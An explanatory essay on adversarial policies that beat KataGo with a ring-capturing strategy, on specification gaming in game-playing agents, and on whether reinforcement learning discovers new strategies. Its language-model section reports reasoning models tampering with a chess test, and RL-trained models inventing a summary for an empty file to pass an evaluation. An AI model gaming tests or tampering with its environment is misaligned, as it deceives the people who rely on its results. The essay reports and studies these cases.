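People had found weaknesses in both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, but KataGo seemed much harder to exploit. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 to play against and to analyse their games, and none was known to have a reliable way of beating it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won almost all its games against KataGo with a strategy that Go players had not known, but a novice could beat the program.

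### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the *adversary*, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They also changed its Monte Carlo tree search. In the usual version, a program predicts the opponent's moves by choosing them as it would choose its own, but the adversary took them from KataGo's policy. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they did not have to examine the numbers inside its network.

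An untrained program would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn very little. The adversary therefore began against an early, weak version that did not search, and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network available, which dated from June 2022, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 simulations per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Both programs were trained to win, but the adversary learned a completely different way of playing because it trained against a different opponent.

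### A win that depended on the scoring rules

The researchers' earliest adversary used a much simpler trick. When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used rules designed for computers, under which the game ends when both players pass, and nearly all the stones stay on the board for scoring. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

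In a typical game, the adversary enclosed one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured them but passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Its scattered stones stopped much of KataGo's territory from counting, while its own corner counted in full. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search.

Some people objected that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or had been set up, to play as people do, and that it would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and that they had configured it to use those rules and switched off its optional features for human-style passing. Passing was therefore a mistake. But the objection is still a good reason not to read much into the result, because the adversary won through a scoring convention without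 having to capture anything important. The trick also stopped working once KataGo's search ran 32 simulations per move.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo, and it learned a strategy that did not depend on passing.

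### How the ring strategy works

The new adversary starts with a small group that looks certain to die. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic group*. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, so that it has enemy stones on both sides. Unless KataGo acts, the ring will eventually run out of *liberties*, the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside.

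In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started its inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, and therefore the game. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

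The next table gives the results against the June 2022 network without the ban on passing. The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human from about 128 simulations. At 10 million simulations, one move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The last two percentages come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be ten points too high or too low. More search clearly helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

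The adversary learned to delay its captures long enough that KataGo's search missed the danger. Partway through training, it could beat a version of KataGo that played without search by attacking large groups of various shapes. These attacks failed against even moderate search because the capture came too soon after the decisive mistake. Later, the adversary relied on attacking ring-shaped groups, with a longer delay between the mistake and the capture. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million simulations, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game.

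### Weak players and strong programs

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play it on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search predicted people's replies as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped it much.

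The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any professional on even terms, and nearly any amateur beats the adversary. AlphaStar's designers had expected cycles like this in StarCraft. Earlier research had suggested that these cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger, but the adversary is an exception.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the adversary was still searching as if its opponent were KataGo, and a human novice would have practically no chance against either program.

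Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a summary from a Berkeley research centre, describes him as an amateur. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was unconnected with the team and was then the strongest on KGS. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the same method against several programs.

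Pelrine's wins are the best evidence that the adversary had found a general strategy. He adapted it to different programs and to a board that began with nine enemy stones, which he could hardly have done if it had depended on an exact sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network. His wins are also an unusual case of people learning from an agent, because the strategy is useless against other people.

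### Why the programs misjudge rings

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the networks count a ring's liberties more than once. A network of KataGo's type passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. This can produce a sensible total for a chain of stones with two ends. In a ring, however, the same information may come back to where it started, and the network may count it again because it cannot distinguish it from new information. It might then rate a ring with four liberties as being as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

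On the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a sceptic objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the networks, so any such account was guesswork. Wu's best answer, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the misjudgement often disappears when someone breaks the ring but keeps the other tactical features of the position. Wang and colleagues found the same when they changed the colour of a single stone. These tests are good evidence that the ring shape causes the error, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice.

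### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions containing rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 simulations. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

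Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat that adversary. The other was to replace KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, in which each point of the board can draw directly on information from every other point. If passing information between neighbouring points caused the problem, this design might avoid it.

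The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won with rings.

| Defence | Wins at 4,096 simulations | Wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The May 2024 network did worse than its predecessor even though it had trained on ring positions for longer. Tseng and colleagues attacked the two networks with different adversaries, so the worse result does not mean that KataGo had become more vulnerable.

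After training on ring positions, KataGo was also vulnerable to an entirely different exploit, the "gift" attack. KataGo sacrifices two stones, which normally lets it capture one in return. But the adversary arranges the stones so that the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

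The nine rounds made KataGo good at beating all the earlier adversaries but somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the hardened network, won 81% of its games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it needed 32,768 simulations to reach the level of top humans. Its losses show that a network can misjudge rings even when its design differs from KataGo's, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays itself rarely meets an opponent who builds a hopeless group and then surrounds the stones around it, so it can misjudge the safety of rings and still win nearly every training game.

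A later experiment suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks to imitate a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the attack had a 70% chance of success against the older type of network. Rings are rare in human games too, so the more basic problem may be that neither kind of training includes enough of them.

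### KataGo's robustness since 2024

Ju and colleagues' other network combined the older design with transformer layers, and the attack's chance of success fell to 24%. This is a real improvement, but they tested the network on existing games and did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's own defence had also looked excellent until someone trained a new adversary against it.

KataGo itself switched to a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, reports much stronger play and "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but does not mention rings. The May 2024 network appears to be the latest with a published systematic test. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026, but he did not use the ring strategy, so his win does not show whether the new networks are vulnerable to it. They may well resist the old attacks, but the results so far give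 little reason to expect them to withstand a newly trained attack.

### Whether the problem is peculiar to Go

KataGo had spent years beating opponents who were trying to play good Go and so had no reason to build a group that was bound to die. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could consistently create these rings and win with them. The discovery does little to undermine the studies that used KataGo to judge professional moves, because rings seldom appear in ordinary games.

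The ring is specific to Go, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Gleave and other researchers had earlier beaten simulated humanoid robots with adversaries trained in a similar way, but those robots performed worse than people, so they might have lost because they lacked skill. KataGo plays at a superhuman level, so a general lack of skill does not explain its losses. Still, a weakness shared by several Go programs with similar training is only one more case, and it cannot show how common such weaknesses are in other games.

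Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's may produce more robust players than self-play, though they take more computing power. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a small step in this direction. They did not produce a robust player, but Tseng and colleagues think a much larger variety of attacks might. The main obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences.

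## Agents that surprised their designers: hide-and-seek, a boat race and Q*bert

The adversary that beat KataGo exploited an opponent. Agents can also exploit the game itself or its scoring system. This often happens in games without professional players, where the agent's strategy surprises the researchers who built the game or chose the reward.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

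The reward depends almost entirely on who can see whom. After the preparation time, hiders receive 1 while all of them are hidden and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. An agent loses 10 for straying too far outside the arena. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, yet both teams learned through self-play to use them.

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
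|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the shelters |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

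The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The timing also varied. Baker and colleagues report that, with their standard settings, the agents needed 132 million games before they locked the ramps.

The strategies appeared in this order because each one changed what was worth learning next. Seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders had built something to climb over. Once the seekers used ramps, the hiders could gain by spending part of their preparation time locking the ramps away.

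Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the shelters, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. They expected no new strategies after the hiders locked the ramps, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. After another 270 million games, the seekers began what the researchers called "box surfing".

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so a seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves towards the shelter, and the box moves with it. From the top, the seeker can also see over walls.

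The agents can move a box while standing on it because they have no feet and move by applying a force to their own bodies. The simulator allows this whether or not they are on the ground. Grabbing an object ties it to the agent, so the force moves the box too. A person standing on a box could not move it this way, because their feet would push it backwards as hard as they pulled it forwards.

The researchers themselves had written the rules for moving and grabbing, and both work sensibly for an agent on the floor. They had apparently not considered what would happen if an agent used both while standing on a box. In its post about the project, OpenAI admits that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

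The hiders learned to lock the boxes to prevent box surfing, but this only partly worked. Their reward kept falling afterward, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The agents found other gaps in the physics. Packt Hub, which summarised OpenAI's post, reports that hiders pushed ramps out of the arena and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues add that an early version of the arena had no boundary. Hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it, until OpenAI fenced in the arena and introduced the penalty for leaving.

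### The boat that did not finish

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. The game gives no direct credit for progress towards the finish. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they used the score as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean a well-run race.

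The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

A hypothetical example shows how circling can score more than finishing the race. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat hits 50 of them on its way to the finish, for a total of 5,000. If the three targets in the lagoon return every five seconds, a circling boat earns 300 points per lap, passes 5,000 in 85 seconds, and extends its lead with each lap after that.

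Anyone who knew about the lagoon and the returning targets could have done this sum in advance, but the scoring rule alone would not have been enough. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon, even with the same reward.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the points for hitting targets as a badly designed shaped reward. Potential-based shaping, which OpenAI Five's designers followed only loosely, would have avoided the problem by basing the reward on changes in the boat's position along the course. Driving in a circle would then have earned nothing overall.

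Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, such as imitation learning from human races or having people judge the agent's behaviour. Imitation would probably have worked here, since nearly all human players try to finish. Human judgement is less reliable. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging video of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

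Dharna and colleagues report two exploits from a set of small StarCraft II battles designed for research. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which had shields that recharged. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again, much as the boat waited for its targets. Exploits also appeared in an experiment that rewarded only wins. The agents' results improved steadily, but when the researchers watched them play, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently for them.

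### Two ways to score at Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on an Atari version of the game and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a simple alternative to the usual reinforcement learning methods. In each round, they made 798 copies of a policy network, changed each one slightly at random and had each play a game. They then averaged the 50 copies with the highest scores, giving the best ones more weight, and started the next round from the result. The method uses only the final score and does not estimate which moves earned it.

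One of the resulting policies collected some points and then stopped progressing through the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another, so it could repeat this over and over.

Another policy completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the cubes started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points before the researchers' time limit ended the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues recognised this as a bug but could not explain it.

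The policy could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how they started. The best Q*bert policy in the main results averaged 263,242 points, about what eight games near a million and 22 poor ones would give, so the average is a poor guide to a typical game. Policies from two other training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game*). He did not know the later version's code, but he doubted that the arcade machine would do the same. If he is right, the agent had found a quirk of the later version that would not help it on the original machine.

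The same method also produced a strategy that most players would call good. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best policy scored many points quickly by making a hole at one side of the wall and sending the ball through it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning had found much the same strategy.

### What makes a strategy an exploit

Training kept the policies that made a hole in the Breakout wall and those that exploited the Q*bert bug because both raised the score. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that optimization cannot distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole.

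Krakovna and colleagues put both kinds of result on a single spectrum. Move 37 is at the desirable end. The example at the other end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and the arm turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

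The difference is whether people endorse the result, usually for a reason. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning at Go, which is also what Go players want, so a move that wins within the rules is welcome however strange it looks. The boat's designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for its score. They rejected the circling because it showed that the score was a bad substitute for finishing.

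The same behaviour can be welcome for one purpose and not for another. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole does not matter to researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm maximizes a score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, for example, list the Q*bert bug among their method's successes, while MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) was more critical.

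Box surfing is harder to classify. Quanta Magazine treated it as an innovative use of tools, but Engadget ran the headline "OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek". Baker and colleagues took both positions in the same paper, counting box surfing as one of the six strategies that show how much agents can learn from competition and later listing it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

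Box surfing seems a fair way to win this game, because it breaks no stated rule and the hiders could defend against it. But the researchers also hoped that agents in a realistic physical world would learn skills relevant to people. For that purpose box surfing is an exploit, because nobody can surf on a box across a real floor. More facts about the agents would not settle this disagreement, which is about what the game was for.

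### Chess and an airline ticket

Similar questions have come up with language models, which can read their instructions and write out their reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a test in which the model played an airline's customer service agent. A distressed customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy did not allow, so the model was supposed to refuse. According to The Decoder, the model found that the policy let every customer upgrade to a better cabin, and it proposed upgrading first and then changing the flight under the new ticket's rules.

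The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic considered it good problem-solving but acknowledged that others could see it as reward hacking, a common name for this kind of exploit. The customer would surely approve. The airline might be glad to sell an upgrade, or it might object that its cheapest fares are cheap because passengers cannot change them. Approval therefore also depends on who is asked, and the airline's preference was not in the written policy.

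Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told language models to win against a much stronger chess engine. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, reports that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the test instead of trying to outplay the engine. Older kinds of model, such as GPT-4o, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) puts o3's rate of tampering at 88% of runs.

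Most people who ask for a win at chess would take legal moves for granted, though one could argue in the models' defence that they were told to beat the engine and not told how. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) quotes another OpenAI model, o1-preview, reasoning in a losing position that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Unlike the boat's network, which had no way to represent such a distinction, o1-preview could put it into words, although what a model writes is not always a reliable guide to why it acts.

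Training on rewards seems to make such behaviour more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning, on eight tests that a model could pass by unintended means. In one test, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. It could still score well by inventing a summary in the right format.

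In all four pairs, the later model exploited the tests more often, by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding tests, perhaps because coding made up a large part of the training. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated tests to exploit them.

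## Whether reinforcement learning finds strategies that imitation does not

People who follow AI now use "move 37" as shorthand for a good idea that a machine found and no human would have considered. They often also mean that AI can reach such ideas by learning from reward but not by copying people. Hassabis said something close to this in March 2026. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he said the move showed that AI could go beyond imitating experts and discover entirely new strategies.

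Imitation and self-play both contributed to move 37, which makes it an awkward example. AlphaGo's policy learned to predict human moves, while its value network learned from self-play. AlphaGo Zero allows a cleaner test because its developers also trained a network of the same design on human games.

### One design, two kinds of training

Silver and colleagues trained the human-taught network for three days on amateur games from the KGS server. They then tested that network and two sizes of AlphaGo Zero's network on professional games.

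| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, same size, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The last column is an average squared error, on a scale where rating every game as even would score 0.25. The human-taught network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting who would win. (The paper's text states the second result the other way round, but its table of errors clearly shows the result given here.) The training settings may explain part of the difference, because they gave game results very little weight for the human-taught network to keep it from memorizing them.

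With search added to both, the self-taught player overtook the human-taught one within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues show the gap in playing strength only on a graph. They give exact figures for a related comparison with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. The larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 against Master's 4,858. That gap implies about 87 wins in 100 games, and Zero won 89. Master also kept some hand-made features, so starting from human games may not explain the whole difference.

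These results support the claim that self-play can go further than imitation, at least when the people imitated are amateurs. But the self-taught networks still chose the professional's move about half the time, and the stronger network, which was larger and trained for longer, did so slightly more often than the weaker one.

Imitation and reinforcement learning also trained the networks in similar ways, as both adjusted the network's move probabilities towards a target. For the human-taught network, the target was 100% for the move the human had played, while for AlphaGo Zero it was based on how often its own search had tried each move. If AlphaGo Zero's network gives a move a probability of 1%, but the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 50%. The next search then starts from a better guess.

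AlphaGo Zero was therefore imitating too, but it imitated the moves its own network chose with the help of search, and these moves improved whenever the network did. The reward affected learning through the value function, which was trained on the results of the games and which the search used to evaluate positions. Human game records don't change, so a network that copies them can't improve this way.

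### How an imitator can play a new move

A policy trained to imitate people can beat the people it copied, even without search. If those people make different mistakes, a policy that always picks their most common move will avoid most of the mistakes. But to play a move that people would not, the policy needs some way to discover that an unlikely move is good.

Search can find good moves that imitation might miss, because it can try moves that the policy rated unlikely, as it did with move 37. A value function trained on the results of human games, rather than on self-play, could also rate a new position highly if it resembled positions from which people had won.

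The evaluations in the Seoul match did come from self-play, though. Silver and colleagues trained the value network for that match on fast games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself, and they repeated the process several times.

Search also accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength, adding more than 2,000 Elo points. When the network played its top-rated move without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. Much of the difference in strength between a plain imitator without search and a full self-play program would therefore come from search rather than reinforcement learning.

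### Counting the problems a model can solve

The same question arises with language models. A *base model* has learned to predict text, most of it written by people, so it is a large-scale imitator. Developers often then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

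In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's *k* attempts is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

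| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model's expected score | Trained model's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of hard competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

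A model with hundreds of attempts might get a numerical answer right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 school-level problems that it seldom solved. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the result, and they are even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

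In one of the paper's comparisons, imitation brought new solutions and reinforcement learning did not, which is the reverse of the usual claim about move 37. A model trained to copy the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored above its base model at every number of attempts. But R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show where those solutions first came from.

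Pass@k also cannot distinguish a solution that the base model would never produce from one that it would produce very rarely. If a policy gave a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure Google reported for move 37, the move would turn up in 256 attempts only about 2.5% of the time. Pass@k would therefore usually count it as a move the model can't produce, though AlphaGo's search found move 37.

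### Replies and later results

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, argued that it can add solutions the base model lacks. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers more detailed evidence by tracking individual problems. The study retested problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts as reinforcement learning went on. Some became solvable, including some from a benchmark the model had not trained on. But the model also stopped solving some problems it could solve at first, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains, so the total number of problems solved can fall even when training adds new solutions.

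Some of these gains could still be luck. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and might succeed in the next batch without having learned anything. But the researchers also found that training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by luck.

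*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues, like Yue and colleagues, that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind mainly changes the probabilities of answers the base model could already give. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the hardest problems are such an obstacle because there is no success to reinforce if every attempt fails. In experiments comparing training methods, Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem at a time. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 1,250 such batches.

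OpenAI Five had the same difficulty with Roshan. Its early agents were too weak to kill him until the developers varied his health. The curriculum paper likewise argues that models need some outside structure before they can learn anything about such problems from reward. Self-play in Go supplies some of this structure automatically. One side wins every game, so even two players moving at random produce successes to learn from, and the opponent gets harder to beat only as the agent improves. Self-play is not always enough, as AlphaStar's dependence on human games showed.

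*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) partly reconciles the two sides. A long solution fails if any step fails, so small improvements in each step multiply. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

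This counts as a new strategy only if a new use of an old technique does. The shoulder hit in move 37 was also an old move, and people were surprised that AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Present evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a language model can solve, but the standard method does so unreliably and often loses other solutions. None of these experiments shows that imitation could never have reached the same ideas.

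### "Move 37" in science and mathematics

Hassabis uses the phrase more broadly. In the same March 2026 essay, he described the creativity first seen in move 37 as leading to a new golden age of scientific discovery. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's best-known scientific result, does not fit the comparison well. It learned to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins largely from structures that laboratories had already determined, without playing anything like a game against itself.

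In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) suggests that the nearest precedent for what mathematicians are going through is the experience of Go professionals after AlphaGo. In the few months before the post was published, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems.

One can play down such results by saying that AI mostly finds *counterexamples*, single cases that disprove a general statement. Anthropic's model Fable found one for the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials set out in 1939. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said we learned "essentially nothing" from it, because machines can easily check huge numbers of polynomials.

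That description does not fit the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes only 78 of them, or 21%, as counterexamples. This share is only a rough guide to how the models work, because a counterexample can take as much insight as a proof.

Mathematicians' reactions show more clearly what the solutions have in common with move 37. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes one from Roman Sauer, who had several times used a construction from one branch of mathematics in unexpected places. He found the same construction in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, written before these results, mentions the sceptical view that AI combines existing insights but does not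 make truly new leaps. Both Sauer's example and move 37 are compatible with that view, but Sauer remarks that mathematicians also tend to reuse a few tricks.

People have already built on some of the ideas, as Go professionals did with AlphaGo's. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. Within a week, researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the ideas in OpenAI's October papers to be just as useful once mathematicians understand them.

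AI results may be harder to understand in mathematics than in Go. Fan Hui saw the point of move 37 within seconds, but nobody could confirm that it was good until stronger programs came along. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was confirmed before it was understood. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude models, and a computer has checked the 17 million lines of the proof, but mathematicians cannot yet say why the result is true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

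OpenAI's published solutions were also selected in a way that move 37 was not. AlphaGo had to choose a move in a live game, whereas OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not said which problems the model failed to solve. This makes it harder to tell what kinds of idea the model can and cannot find, though it does not make the solutions any less correct.

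The results also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Leech and colleagues report that each solution took about as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, so the model probably didn't find the solutions through an enormous number of blind attempts. But its skill could have come from human mathematics in its training text, from reward, or from long reasoning on each problem. To separate these, researchers would need to run an experiment like the one with AlphaGo Zero, giving a base model and its reward-trained version the same 4,000 problems, proof checker and computing power.

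## Why the reward alone did not predict the strategies

Nearly all the developers in these cases knew exactly what reward their agents received, yet the agents surprised many of them. One explanation has three steps. A reward defines good play but does not show which moves achieve it, so finding them takes the kind of search that training performs. The same reward can also fit several stable ways of playing. Which one an agent learns depends on its starting data, how it explores, its opponents and the rules of the game. There is good evidence for each step, but there is also a serious objection, and some things about trained agents are quite predictable.

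### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, asks what a weak chess player believes when he believes that Kasparov is better than another grandmaster. If he has to guess either man's next move, he can only name the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief lets him predict only the result, that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't tell which way the car will turn at the next junction but is confident of arriving, because she knows where the driver wants to go and trusts him to find the way.

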